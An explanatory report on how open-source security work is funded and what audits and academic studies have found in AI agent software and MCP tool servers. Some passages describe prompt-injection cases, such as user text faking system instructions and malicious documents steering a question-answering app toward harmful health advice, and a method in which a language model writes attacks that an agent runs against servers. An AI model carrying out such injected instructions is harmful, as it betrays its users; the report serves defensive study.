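Three famous cases can't show whether funding usually improves security, because well-funded projects that avoid such failures rarely get written about. *O$$ Security*, a 2024 DFRLab study for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, looked for a relationship between funding and security across many projects.

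The researchers took the 1,000 most popular packages in each of two large registries, PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A tool searched for signs of six kinds of funding:

- sponsorship of the project's organisation through GitHub, the largest site for sharing code
- GitHub sponsorship of any of its top three contributors
- payments from Tidelift, a company that passes business customers' money to maintainers
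- donations through the fundraising site Open Collective
- support from NumFOCUS, a non-profit for scientific software
- a place in Google Summer of Code, which pays newcomers to work on open source

A second tool, OpenSSF's Scorecard, rated each project from 0 to 10 on security practices such as fuzzing, signing releases and fixing known flaws. The researchers compared the ratings of funded and unfunded projects.

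Python packages funded by Tidelift, Open Collective or organisational sponsors scored at least about a point higher on average. In npm, only Open Collective and organisational sponsorship was associated with better overall scores. Sponsorship of individual developers seemed to make little difference. Projects with several funders also tended to do better, starting at two funders in Python and three in npm. Unexpectedly, funded npm projects were less likely than unfunded ones to use tools that keep their components up to date.

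The study examined whether more money means better security, but the funding tool recorded only whether a project had a source of money, not how much it got. The data also come from a single point in time. A well-run project with several active maintainers is better at attracting sponsors, and it would probably have scored well without their money. Tidelift also requires the projects it pays to publish a security policy, and Scorecard gives marks for having one, which explains part of the link between Tidelift funding and higher scores.

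Scorecard also measures a project's security practices rather than the flaws in its code, so an audit that found and fixed ten serious bugs might not raise the score. The tool counts recent activity in a project's favour, so Jia Tan's steady work on xz would, if anything, have improved its score.

DFRLab cites one piece of evidence that payment came before the improvement. Tidelift followed 26 projects for 20 months while paying them to improve particular Scorecard results. Their scores rose steadily, while those of other projects stayed level or fell. The group was small, and Tidelift chose the projects, paid them and reported the results. The evidence mainly shows that maintainers will do a specific task for money. When Tidelift asked about continuing without the payments, 55% were neutral or unlikely to do so.

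*A Toolkit for Measuring the Impacts of Public Funding*, published later in 2024, repeats the correlation between funding and security practices but does not test it again. It recommends funding security together with general maintenance. A stronger test would track funding and scores over several years, or give grants to randomly chosen projects. DFRLab considered a randomised trial but found it too expensive, and in many projects it wasn't clear who should receive the money.

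### What to expect with agent software

If agent software follows the same pattern, a project will get most of its money after its own flaw has made the news. Some evidence already points the other way. In March 2026, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI gave $12.5 million for open-source security. Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF were to manage the money (Linux Foundation, 2026). The grants average nearly $1.8 million per donor, while each founding backer of the Core Infrastructure Initiative promised $300,000 over three years. But they are for open source in general, and it is unclear how much will reach agent frameworks and tool servers that have not yet had a public failure.

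A grant's lasting effect is easier to check, by seeing whether anyone is still paid to work on the project two years after the grant ends. OpenSSL would pass this test, but the two time-keeping projects probably would not. The public-funding toolkit reports that roughly 60% of publicly funded projects continued development after their money ran out, though that development may not have included security work.

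Choosing projects by popularity is also risky. OpenSSF wanted to spend $1.85 million in the first year of its plan on identifying critical projects, because the companies that distribute software often keep download figures private. Public counts also miss businesses that install from their own internal copies, as DFRLab notes. Log4j and xz mostly reached people as parts of other software. For agents, download counts also don't measure what the software can access. A mail server with 300 users, who have all connected it to a company mailbox, may deserve an audit more than a weather tool with 30,000. A fair test would be to check whether a funder's ranking from before an incident included the project that failed.

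Most agent software is also very new. The flaw in Log4j went unreported for more than eight years, while MCP has existed for only two, so its tool servers have had less time to accumulate forgotten code, but also less time to find a second maintainer. The risk is spread across thousands of small programs, so a plan to review the 200 most important ones would leave most of them unreviewed.

AI developers and their cloud partners have the most money for this work, and some of them are the same companies whose staff moved from open-source security to AI after 2022. They now have a direct commercial interest in agents that people can trust, which none of OpenSSL's users had to the same degree. But their models also make an attack like the one on xz easier. Jia Tan had to spend more than two years writing convincing patches, and an attacker could now have a model write most of the patches, for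 many small projects at once.

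## How much agent software has been tested, and what was found?

In late 2024, OpenSSF's Alpha-Omega programme paid for a security review of 25 popular open-source AI projects. Korczynski and Korczynski of the security company Ada Logics did the review with support from OSTIF. The projects included the agent frameworks LangChain and LlamaIndex, the agents AutoGPT and AgentGPT, and Flowise, a tool for building applications around language models, but only about six of the 25 were agent software. Eight were tools for training models, and three were programs for running models on the user's own hardware.

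The reviewers checked how each project handled security. Nineteen ran no static security scanner, and only one of the other six ran its scanner on every change. Sixteen had no security policy, which tells outsiders how to report a flaw privately. Twenty depended on outside packages with known flaws, and five of those projects had 100 or more such packages, although in a few projects most of these were in example code that users were unlikely to deploy. No project consistently had two maintainers approve each change, and many merged some changes without any review.

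Korczynski and Korczynski also spent four hours reading each project's code, or 100 hours in all, and found 10 flaws specific to AI. That labour would cost roughly $15,000 at the $300,000 per person-year that OpenSSF used for budgeting.

Several of these came from an old programming mistake. One application joined messages from different people into a single string, separated by markers, and passed it to the model. It didn't remove the markers from what outsiders typed, so attackers could end their own message early and start another that looked like a system instruction. A developer can fix this by filtering out the markers. Another application answered questions about documents that users uploaded, and a malicious document could make it give harmful health advice or leave out what other documents said. The reviewers couldn't point to a faulty line of code and knew of no mechanism that would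 prevent the attack, so paying the maintainer for a repair would not have helped much.

The reviewers also wrote fuzzing harnesses for one project whose programming language allows memory errors, and connected them to Google's OSS-Fuzz service. The harnesses found nearly 50 bugs. At least 10 were relevant to security, as many as the AI-specific flaws found in all 100 hours of reading. OSS-Fuzz can keep running the tests after the grant ends.

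### Projects with a clean record

Thirteen of the 25 projects had published flaws with CVE numbers in the previous two years, and 12 had none. The reviewers searched for signs of security work on those 12 and found none. A flaw gets a CVE number only if somebody looks for it, reports it and has it published. Nobody seems to have looked for flaws in these 12 projects, so their lack of CVE numbers is hardly evidence that they are safe.

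The reviewers kept the findings anonymous to protect users, so outsiders can't check how many of the 10 new flaws were in those 12 projects. Anyone who compares projects by counting CVEs will tend to prefer one that nobody has examined. This is a version of the problem Akerlof described in the used-car market, where buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones.

These counts date from late 2024 and early 2025, and the projects have changed since. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) lists a 2025 flaw in Flowise that involved running commands without proper authorisation. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) names LangChain among the frameworks that have adopted MCP, which was only weeks old when the review began. Some of the 19 projects without a scanner may well have one by now. The figures are a baseline for a repeat review.

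### Seven studies of tool servers

Tool servers have since had more attention, mainly from universities. In the summer of 2025, Li and Gao collected 67,057 entries from six registries and ran a static scanner on the code listed in four of them. They counted only flaws in tools that an agent could call. They flagged 833 servers, from 1.2% of those in one registry to 4.4% in another. Some servers appear more than once, so the number of separate projects may be lower. They checked 41 of the flagged servers by hand and confirmed a flaw in 37.

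Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-in-SoS*, studied a smaller sample of more popular projects, 222 Python projects with more than 100 GitHub stars. They ran the scanners CodeQL and Joern on all of them and a Cisco scanner on some. At least one warning remained for 191 projects, or 86%. There were 15,962 warnings in total, about 84 per flagged project.

Sun and colleagues went further and attacked the servers through an agent. Their program first looks for a path from a tool's parameters to a dangerous function, such as one that runs system commands. A language model then writes an ordinary-looking request, and an agent carries it out against a running copy of the server. The program checks whether the attacker's text reached the dangerous function and had a visible effect, and if not, it changes the request and tries again. One flaw took eight rounds to confirm because the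 agent kept correcting a strange file path before passing it on. In 39,884 repositories, the team confirmed 106 previously unreported flaws.

Code doesn't show how an owner has configured a server, so researchers in two other studies contacted servers already running on the internet. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 servers, 40.55% of which let any program use their tools without credentials. The team then tested the login process of 119 servers that use OAuth, a standard for giving a program limited access to an account without sharing the password, and found at least one flaw in every server.

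*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) describes tests by a single researcher, who found 640 live servers in July 2026 and ran a wider set of attacks on 414 of them. Of those 414, 91.8% did not use OAuth. Padilla confirmed the most serious results by hand, then filed 68 security advisories. One was for a server that put a user's text straight into a database query. Another was for a server that could be made to contact its cloud provider's internal credentials service.

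The last two studies started from flaws that other people had already reported. In *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) collected 53 flaws in 45 servers and looked at what the maintainers did about them. They also read the descriptions of 1,856 tools from 100 servers, and only 7% mentioned any security limits. In the other study, He and colleagues searched the CVE records for "MCP" and kept 24 of the 119 results. Most of the rest used "MCP" to mean something else, such as chip packaging.

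| Study | Sample | Method | Flaw rate | Disclosure outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Gao, October 2025 | 67,057 entries in six registries; code from four | Static scan; 41 flagged servers checked by hand | 1.2% to 4.4%, depending on registry | No reply from the registry mcp.so |
| Kumar and colleagues, March 2026 | 222 popular Python projects | Static scan | 86% with at least one warning | Reports sent to owners; no response rate |
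| Zhou and colleagues, May 2026 | 7,973 live servers; 119 tested in depth | Authentication checks and login tests | 40.55% without authentication; all 119 flawed | 9 CVE numbers |
| Sun and colleagues, May 2026 | 39,884 repositories | Static scan, then attacks through an agent | 106 confirmed flaws, about 0.3% | 67 CVE numbers |
| Shi and colleagues, July 2026 | 53 reported flaws in 45 servers | Study of reports and patches | None, since every server had a flaw | 41 flaws patched, 12 not |
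| Padilla, August 2026 | 414 of 640 live servers | Live attacks | 91.8% without OAuth; 68 confirmed flaws | 19 advisories public, 49 under embargo |
| He and colleagues, November 2026 | 24 flaws from 119 CVE records | Study of records | None, since the sample is of flaws | Flaws already public |

Automatic scanners have now checked a large share of public tool servers. Sun and colleagues covered Python, TypeScript and JavaScript, which they estimate make up 83.7% of the MCP ecosystem, but they looked for only three types of flaw. Far fewer servers have been tested with live attacks. Padilla tested 414 MCP endpoints, equal to about 2% of the more than 21,000 that the internet-scanning company Censys counted in May 2026.

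### Why the rates run from 0.3% to 100%

The two studies of live servers report different shares without authentication, 40.55% in Zhou and colleagues' study and 91.8% in Padilla's, partly because they define it differently. Padilla counts every server without OAuth, including those that ask for a password-like key. Under that definition, Zhou and colleagues' figure would be 69.55%.

Some of the remaining gap probably exists because Padilla could not test servers that refused every request, and those are more likely to have a strict login. In one of Padilla's scans, 106 of 464 servers (23%) let anyone call a tool without credentials. That is a better measure of how many servers are open to everybody, although some of the keys on other servers were empty or easy to guess.

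Not every open server is dangerous. Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data. But one was a company's internal customer database, where anyone could read more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

The 100% rate comes from a very narrow sample. Zhou and colleagues began with 2,428 servers that used OAuth and kept those that let any new program register itself, because they could test these without arranging access with each owner. They then removed duplicates and servers they couldn't test, including 316 with strict corporate access controls. The remaining 119 are about 5% of the OAuth servers and quite possibly less carefully secured than the rest. The most common type of flaw, found in 96.6% of the servers tested, was in self-registration, the feature used to select them.

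The largest gap is between Kumar and colleagues' 86% and Sun and colleagues' 0.3%, both from source code. Kumar's team counted 51 types of weakness, and more than half of the warnings concerned missing or faulty authentication and authorisation. Many tool servers run only on the user's own computer, where the operating system blocks access by other people, so a missing login may do no harm. Like Endor Labs' 82%, the 86% describes code that somebody ought to check. Kumar's study also puts about two thirds of the flagged projects in a "high" or "very high" risk band, but it sets the bands by the lowest and highest scores in the sample, so "high" means high compared with the other projects.

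The 0.3%, on the other hand, almost certainly underestimates serious flaws as a whole. Sun and colleagues looked only for command injection, path traversal and requests to internal network addresses. They left out login flaws, database injection and anything already published. Their program also has to start each server in isolation, which fails if the server needs an outside service to run.

They tested two other scanners on 130 servers with known flaws and 130 that two experts had examined and found free of such flaws. Cisco's scanner missed 73.1% of the flawed servers and wrongly flagged 24.6% of the others. MCPSafetyScanner, an academic tool, missed 63.8% and wrongly flagged 43.1%. If 1% of 10,000 servers had a flaw of this kind, Cisco's scanner would, at those rates, catch 27 of the 100 flawed servers and raise about 2,400 false alarms. Someone would have to read roughly 90 reports for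 each real flaw found.

This comparison is a little unfair to Cisco's scanner, which judges tools largely by their descriptions and looks for malicious ones. It also favors Sun's program, which missed only 7.7% of the 130 flawed servers but had itself discovered 67 of them. The program caught at least 53 (84%) of the other 63, still far better than either rival, and raised no false alarms on the 130 sound servers.

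The most believable range for injection flaws that an agent can trigger is therefore 0.3% to 4.4%, far below 86%. Sun's team confirmed the lower figure. The upper figure is the top of Li and Gao's range, and most of their findings held up when they checked them. Among 39,884 repositories, that range would mean about 100 to 1,750 flawed servers.

Researchers disagree on how many flaws are already public. Searches for CVE records about MCP up to February 2026 returned 116 results for Shi and colleagues and 119 for He and colleagues. Shi and colleagues judged 35 to be flaws in open-source tool servers. He and colleagues accepted only 24 flaws in MCP software of any kind, 11 of them in servers, because they excluded records that were incomplete or mentioned MCP only in passing. Of those 24 flaws, 21 were rated critical or high severity, but people are more likely to request a CVE number for a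 serious flaw than for a minor one.

### What maintainers did with the reports

Shi and colleagues give the fullest account of how maintainers respond. Maintainers fixed 33 of the 53 flaws as high priority and 8 as low priority, answered 9 reports without fixing the flaw, and did not respond to the other 3. Fixes came an average of 37.3 days after the first public report, during which attackers could read about the flaw. The 12 unfixed flaws had been public for an average of 92.3 days when the researchers stopped counting.

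The average fix changed 204 lines of code in three or four files. That is a lot of work for a volunteer, and four of the 41 patched flaws were still exploitable. In Markdownify, a server that converts web pages to text, an attacker could make the server fetch pages from its owner's private network. The patch blocked private addresses, but another user soon pointed out that the check was minimal and attackers could get around it.

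Response rates for all tool servers are probably worse than these. The 53 flaws came from the US vulnerability database and the public pages of 100 popular projects, so they would not include a flaw reported privately to an abandoned project that never replied. Padilla also contacted the owners of less prominent servers. Some patched within a day, others did not reply for weeks, and some had abandoned their projects while the software was still online. Most of Padilla's 68 advisories were still under a 90-day embargo, so there is no overall response rate yet.

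Li and Gao couldn't find contact details for several server owners whose access tokens had leaked, so they reported the leaks to mcp.so, the registry that displayed the tokens. The registry never replied, but the working tokens were gone when Li and Gao checked again. They also told the maker of Cursor, a popular coding program, that the program could call a tool from the wrong server when two tools had the same name. The company classed this as a functional issue rather than a security flaw.

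Live servers can also disappear before their owners hear about a problem. Of the servers that Padilla found on 21 July 2026, 41.6% were gone three days later, though only 9 of the 41 most dangerous ones were. A server that goes offline may come back at another address with the same flaw, so its disappearance doesn't show that the flaw was fixed.

Shi and colleagues suggest a stopgap that doesn't depend on the maintainer. They add warnings about risky parameters to a tool's description and have the model review each call before making it. In tests with 792 malicious prompts on OpenAI's GPT-4o, the two steps together cut the share of successful attempts from 56.61% to 0.04%, and the review alone cut it to 2.19%. This takes much less work than rewriting 204 lines of code, but GPT-4o is now an old model, and anyone who can reach the server without going through a model can still exploit the flaw.

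Repairs help most in code that many projects share. Five of the 24 flaws that He and colleagues accepted were in software development kits, the ready-made code developers use to build tool servers. One kit, for TypeScript, originally shipped without protection against an attack that lets a malicious website reach servers on the visitor's own computer. A single new release turned the protection on for every project that updated. A funder with money for one audit would probably protect more people by auditing such a kit than any single server built with it.

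### Universities as testers

Alpha-Omega's grant for the 25-project review is the clearest case of someone paying specifically for security testing. The US National Science Foundation partly funded Li and Gao at the University of Delaware. Four of the other tool-server studies came mainly from New Mexico State, Fudan, Zhejiang and Tongji universities. These universities contribute researchers' time, which estimates of open-source security funding seldom include. The payment company Visa and the security company Palo Alto Networks employ He and colleagues. Padilla, who produced the 68 advisories in about ten weeks, is an independent researcher.

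Academic testers have a reason to examine software that no customer would pay to audit. They can publish a flaw whether the server has ten users or ten thousand, and a larger sample makes a better paper. Sun and colleagues list flaws in projects with 158, 165 and 11,000 GitHub stars. This partly avoids the free-rider problem, because the researcher benefits regardless of how many users share the cost.

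But the same incentive affects what researchers study. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews 85 papers on agent security from 2023 to 2025. About two thirds dealt with ways of manipulating what a model reads, such as prompt injection. Only four (4.7%) dealt with tool misuse, code injection or escapes from a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain a program. Papers on attacks outnumbered papers on defence by 3.9 to 1. Most of the tool-server studies appeared in 2026, after the period the review covers, so the share of papers on tools has probably risen.

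Researchers also get little credit for writing patches or repeating last year's scan, but some do leave data or tools that others can use. Since publishing their paper, He and colleagues have kept adding to their dataset. Padilla released a testing program, as did Sun and colleagues. Sun's takes about 15 minutes per server, so repeating the whole scan would take roughly 10,000 hours of machine time, plus model fees and people to handle the reports.

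The results also depended on the choice of model. Sun and colleagues tried different models for writing and scoring attacks on the 130 servers with known flaws. With GPT-5.4-mini, the program triggered flaws in up to 88 of them, but with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 it did so in at most two, because the model refused to write the attacks. Free credits for a model that refuses such requests would be of little use for this kind of testing.

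## What do shared grant programmes pay for?

Alpha-Omega could pay for the review of 25 AI projects because several technology companies give it money to spend on software they don't own. Programmes like this reduce the free-rider problem, since each donor pays only part of the cost and nobody has to track down the other users of a particular piece of software. They pay for audits, salaries, training and emergency repairs. Most of the money has gone to software much older than AI agents.

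### How a sponsored audit works

In 2025 Brink and Chaincode Labs, two organisations that support work on Bitcoin, paid for an audit of Bitcoin Core, the main program used to run the Bitcoin network. OSTIF arranged the audit and the security firm Quarkslab carried it out. According to OSTIF's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), the auditors focused on the code that receives messages from other computers and the parts those messages can affect, such as the code that checks new transactions.

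OSTIF agrees on the scope with the maintainers, then scores the security firms and picks a team. The auditors read and test the code, report what they find, and work with the maintainers on fixes. OSTIF mediates any disagreements, follows up on the fixes and publishes the report. The project doesn't choose or pay its own auditor, so it can't shop around for a lenient one. Anderson found that sellers did shop around in this way under the Common Criteria.

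Whoever pays usually chooses the project. OSTIF invites donors to fund an audit of any project they use or feel strongly about. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, hosts Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, and pays for its audits. An audit is of little use unless the maintainers cooperate, but few maintainers can afford to order one. Alpha-Omega takes applications, so the maintainer of a small tool server can ask it for funding.

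OSTIF put $2.8 million from ten funders into open-source security in 2025. Eight firms did the audits, and 49 projects had a direct review. Maintainers fixed all 50 findings rated medium or worse and 80% of the 181 minor ones, or about 84% overall. That is somewhat below the figure OSTIF's managing director, Amir Montazery, gave in his talk. In the study of 53 reported flaws in tool servers, maintainers patched only 41. Those maintainers had not agreed to a review beforehand, and most probably had no auditor helping with the patch.

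OSTIF spent about 13% of its money on overhead. The remaining $2.4 million or so comes to roughly $50,000 for each project reviewed. Amazon Web Services (AWS) paid more per audit, an average of $74,000 across a programme of ten in 2022 and 2023. Those audits found 19 critical or high-severity flaws, and the projects fixed all of them.

### Alpha-Omega's $7 million

Alpha-Omega spent more than $7 million in 2025, and audits were a fairly small part of it. Alpha-Omega's *Scaling Open Source Security with AI* gives the breakdown:

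- over $3.5 million for security engineers at major open-source foundations
- $1.75 million for package registries
- $1.25 million for more than 60 "focused" audits

The remaining half a million dollars or more has no breakdown, though Alpha-Omega also held dozens of meetings and workshops.

The average audit cost just under $21,000 ($1.25 million divided by 60). That is less than a third of what AWS paid and about a tenth of the $220,000 that OpenSSF once allowed for a code review with repairs. At the $300,000 per person-year that OpenSSF used for budgeting, it pays for three and a half weeks of one specialist's time. An auditor could read a small tool server properly in that time, but in a large framework could cover perhaps one risky component, or set up fuzzing and leave it running.

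The results also suggest that many of these reviews were short. OpenSSF's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists the combined results of "audits and engagements" as 52 fixed vulnerabilities, six threat models (written accounts of how someone might attack a project) and five fuzzing frameworks. That is less than one fixed vulnerability per project, and around $24,000 per fixed vulnerability if the whole $1.25 million went on this work. Funding may also have varied widely between projects. If Alpha-Omega counted each of the 25 AI projects separately, though each got only four hours of code reading, other projects probably got much more than the $20,000 average.

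OpenSSF (2026) instead reports $5.8 million invested in 14 critical projects that year, along with the 60 audits and engagements. The most likely explanation is that the $5.8 million leaves out the audits, because adding $1.25 million for them gives $7.05 million, which matches Alpha-Omega's "over $7M". Neither organisation confirms this, and it doesn't explain the 2024 totals, where OpenSSF's figure for Alpha-Omega's grants was the larger one, at nearly $6 million compared with Alpha-Omega's own nearly $4.5 million. Outsiders can rely on these totals only to within a million dollars or two.

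OpenSSF's Technical Advisory Council gave a further $663,248 to 14 of OpenSSF's own technical initiatives for audits, technical writers, mentoring and development. These initiatives are separate from the 14 outside projects that received Alpha-Omega grants.

Paying for engineers makes sense after Heartbleed, when OpenSSL lacked people rather than reports of flaws. A resident engineer can keep dealing with flaws as they appear. A grant from Alpha-Omega helped Drupal, a system for building websites, manage 256 AI-assisted security advisories in five months, whereas a one-off audit would have added to that workload.

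Very little of this money can be shown to have reached agent software. Alpha-Omega's *Quarterly Report Q3 2025* (2025) describes work at the Apache and Eclipse foundations, on the operating system FreeBSD and on Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser. Alpha-Omega's audits in 2026 included the encryption library Mbed TLS and vLLM, a program for running language models. The organisation rightly calls vLLM an AI project, but vLLM isn't agent software, because it only supplies the model's answers and doesn't call tools. The clearest case of money reaching agent software is still the 25-project review, which included about six agent projects.

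Agents do benefit indirectly. Many tool servers run on Node.js, and users install them from the registries that Alpha-Omega supports. One improvement to those registries is trusted publishing, which replaces a publisher's long-lived password or token with a short-lived credential, so thieves have less to steal. Trusted publishing wouldn't have prevented the postmark-mcp attack, because the package's own publisher added the malicious line.

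### The $12.5 million grant

The March 2026 grant from Anthropic, OpenAI and five other donors was large for Alpha-Omega, which had given out a little over $20 million in its first four years. AWS contributed $2.5 million. The Linux Foundation did not say how much each of the other donors gave, or how Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF would divide the money.

Alpha-Omega wants the money to help critical projects use AI to find and fix exploitable flaws, to get advanced AI security tools to at least 10,000 critical projects before attackers have them, and to make at least 100,000 maintainers aware of such tools and able to use them. Spread over 10,000 projects, the $12.5 million comes to $1,250 each, which would pay for guidance and some help setting up a tool, but not an audit. The same sum would buy about 600 audits at Alpha-Omega's average price or about 170 at the price AWS paid.

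OpenSSF intends to help maintainers sort through AI-generated reports. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux kernel developer, warned in the announcement that "grant funding alone is not going to help solve the problem". Maintainers also need people to help them read the reports.

Neither manager appears to have published how much of the grant it has spent, or on what. Alpha-Omega has reported plenty of work since March, including the Drupal advisories, the vLLM audit and new memory checks for part of the Linux kernel, but it doesn't attribute any of it to the $12.5 million. There is no sign yet that the grant has paid for testing an agent framework or a tool server.

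### GitHub's $10,000 and three weeks of training

The GitHub Secure Open Source Fund has the best public record of supporting agent software, though the sums are small. Each project gets $10,000 in cash, and its maintainers attend a three-week course. One week covers the basics of open-source security, another covers threat modelling and secure coding, and the third covers AI security and handling reported flaws. In-kind support includes a year's access to GitHub's security specialists and credits for Microsoft's cloud service.

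According to GitHub's *What 50 open source projects taught us about security*, the fund pays a project $6,000 during the course, then $2,000 after security check-ins at six and 12 months. This schedule gives maintainers some reason to keep going after the course, which matters because many of the maintainers Tidelift had paid were unsure about continuing without the money. The latest group began in April 2026, so its final payments aren't due until spring 2027.

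The first three groups contained 138 projects and received $1.38 million. GitHub's *Securing the AI software supply chain* reports 191 new CVE numbers and more than 600 leaked passwords or keys found and dealt with. These are real results, but GitHub didn't compare the projects with similar ones it turned down. It also reports that 99% of the third group finished with GitHub's core security features switched on. That is a useful step and shows that maintainers followed the course, but it doesn't show that their code had fewer flaws.

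CAMEL-AI, an open-source framework for getting several agents to work together, joined one of the first two groups. Its maintainers set up CodeQL to scan every proposed change, turned on a check for leaked keys, and wrote a security policy and an incident response plan. They also strengthened the controls that make an agent ask a person before doing something risky. Most of the 25 AI projects in Alpha-Omega's review lacked either a scanner or a security policy, so this help addressed common gaps. But it dealt mostly with ordinary software security. CAMEL-AI's *Securing the Open Source Supply Chain* lists prompt injection, which it calls "the big one", as a matter for future research.

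At least six of the 50 projects in the fourth group are agent software. LangChain and Deep Agents are frameworks, Nasiko is a platform for running agents, and OpenClaw is an agent that people run on their own machines. Serena and n8n-MCP are tool servers, which let agents edit code and build automated workflows. The OpenClaw project wrote an incident plan and audited its automated GitHub workflows. The Nasiko project dealt with a real supply-chain problem and tightened control of the outside packages it uses.

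CAMEL-AI and ACI.dev, a tool-calling platform from the third group, bring the total to eight agent projects out of 188. Full payments to these eight come to $80,000 of about $1.88 million, or 4%. The two tool servers account for $20,000, roughly the price of one Alpha-Omega audit.

### What the home of MCP collects and spends

The Agentic AI Foundation, which took over MCP from Anthropic, has much more money. Its *Members* page lists annual dues of $350,000 for Platinum members, $200,000 for Gold and between $5,000 and $75,000 for Silver, depending on company size. These rates are for companies already in the Linux Foundation, and others pay more. Universities and non-profits join free.

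All eight Platinum places are taken, which should bring in $2.8 million a year. The foundation started with 18 Gold members, according to The Stack. Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced another 18 in February, along with 79 Silver members, and Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026) added 4 Gold and 27 Silver in May. If nobody has left, 40 Gold members pay $8 million a year, and the 106 new Silver members pay at least $530,000. At list price, total dues are therefore at least $11 million a year, more than Alpha-Omega spent on all of open source in 2025. The total could be several million higher, because many Silver members probably pay more than the minimum.

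How much of this goes on security is unclear. The foundation's board set up a working group on security and privacy, one of seven such groups. Agentic AI Foundation describes the group but mentions no budget for it. In October 2026 the foundation's website offered articles on hardening tool servers, an MCP certification, awards for technical excellence and many events, but showed no sign of security grants or an audit programme. Members' engineers also contribute labour. Agentic AI Foundation notes that the July 2026 version of MCP tightened the rules for authorisation, which helps every tool server whose maintainer adopts it.

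Ten audits at the price AWS paid would cost $740,000, less than 7% of the minimum dues, and would be enough to examine the most widely used MCP development kits. Platinum members influence the budget, and most of the servers that need testing belong to people outside the foundation.

### Three new alliances

In the summer of 2026, several industry groups began to put money and staff into repairs because people were finding many more flaws with AI. Poireault (2026) reports in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* that OpenSSL's security inbox went from about nine messages a month to around 70.

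**Akrites** pays for a shared response team. Its founding members, which include large technology companies, banks and AI developers, contribute engineers and money, and Alpha-Omega provides an undisclosed amount of starting funds. The team coordinates reports of the same flaw, works on a fix and sends it to the project's maintainers. Linux Foundation (2026) says Akrites will step in as "maintainer of last resort" if a critical package has no active maintainer. This could help with abandoned tool servers, but only if they count as critical.

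Some open-source developers are unhappy with the arrangement. On a public mailing list, Eli Schwartz complained that Akrites offers projects patches when they have been asking for money (Openwall, 2026). He had also heard that members can pay their dues in AI model credits, which would make the programme's budget look larger than its supply of cash, but he gave no source. Schwartz believed that Akrites would take over from maintainers who were too slow, but David Wheeler replied that it would do so only where a package has no active maintainer (Openwall, 2026). Even so, active volunteers still have to review the patches unpaid. Akrites also works confidentially and has named no agent project that it has helped, so outsiders can't tell whether any has benefited.

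**The Open Source Enterprise Resiliency Alliance (OSERA)** pays for security fixes to old versions of software that banks still run. A company on its governing board pays $100,000 a year, and others pay between $15,000 and $90,000, according to the Linux Foundation's *OSERA Directed Fund Participation Agreement*. The Linux Foundation keeps 9% of the first million dollars for administration and 6% of anything above that. Compare the Cloud's *Six global banks complete open source security pilot* reports that the pilot patched four Java frameworks. FINOS, the financial-industry foundation behind OSERA, now features software including Log4j and the Java framework Spring, but no agent software.

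Anyone can build the patched versions from the public code, so OSERA also has a free-rider problem. Members pay for ready-made releases that come with evidence regulators will accept, and the largest contributors also decide which software OSERA works on next. OpenSSL's support contracts similarly offer customers a private benefit alongside public fixes.

**The Open Secure AI Alliance**, which the chipmaker NVIDIA introduced in July, is the only one of the three that is mainly about AI. Its members share open models, tools and research for defending software and agents. They have also proposed a confidential exchange for reports of AI incidents and near misses. The alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* mentions no grants or money for audits. Maintainers may be able to use the tools, but they will have to find the time to run them.

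### Do funders favour famous projects?

Shared grant programmes clearly favour well-known projects, at least in part. GitHub invited OpenClaw because it was the fastest-growing open-source project on the site. LangChain was in both Alpha-Omega's review and GitHub's fourth group, and Deep Agents, from the same company, took another of the 50 places. OSTIF tells potential funders that a published audit will bring them publicity, and a report on Kubernetes attracts more publicity than a report on a mail server with one maintainer.

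Starting with popular software also lets a funder protect more people on a fixed budget, because an audit costs about the same however many people use the code. GitHub points to Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used library that affected companies everywhere. In the invented example, a $50,000 audit saved each of 500 firms $1,000 a year. If only 20 firms used the same tool server, the audit would save them $20,000 a year in total, which is less than it cost.

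This argument assumes that the work wouldn't happen otherwise. It is weakest for LangChain, because the company behind it has paying customers and could afford an audit itself. Another $10,000 probably changes little there, but it might be the first money a project like Serena ever receives for security. A funder could ask applicants what security work they already pay for and give preference to widely used projects that pay for none. The 12 popular AI projects where Korczynski and Korczynski found no sign of security work would be good candidates.

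Some funders already support less well-known code. The Kubernetes audit due in early 2026 covered popular non-core components, which earlier reviewers had more reason to skip. OSERA's members choose which software to fund based on what they run, so they pay for crypto-js, an encryption library its original developers no longer maintain. Companies that connect agents to their mailboxes could jointly fund mail servers in the same way, but they would first need to know which ones their staff have installed.

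## What do AI companies contribute, and on what terms?

AI companies pay into shared grant programmes, and several also run their own. The company-run programmes offer little cash and mostly give engineers' time, free scans and credits for using the company's models.

### Patch the Planet

OpenAI started Patch the Planet in June 2026 with the security firm Trail of Bits. Maintainers apply through a short form. Trail of Bits invites people who maintain "something the world depends on" and gives no numerical threshold. Each selected project gets a Trail of Bits engineer for a full week.

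OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes the process. The engineer first asks the maintainers what they need, which might be patches, better automated tests or help checking existing reports. The engineer then searches the code with OpenAI's models. Before a maintainer sees any finding, a person reproduces it, compares it with the project's own documentation, removes duplicates and corrects the severity. The engineers also write and submit patches, but the maintainers decide which to accept and how to disclose the flaws.

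Maintainers also receive six months of ChatGPT Pro (OpenAI's premium subscription) and credits for using OpenAI's models in their development and release work. They may get access to Codex Security, OpenAI's tool for finding flaws. The listed benefits include no cash.

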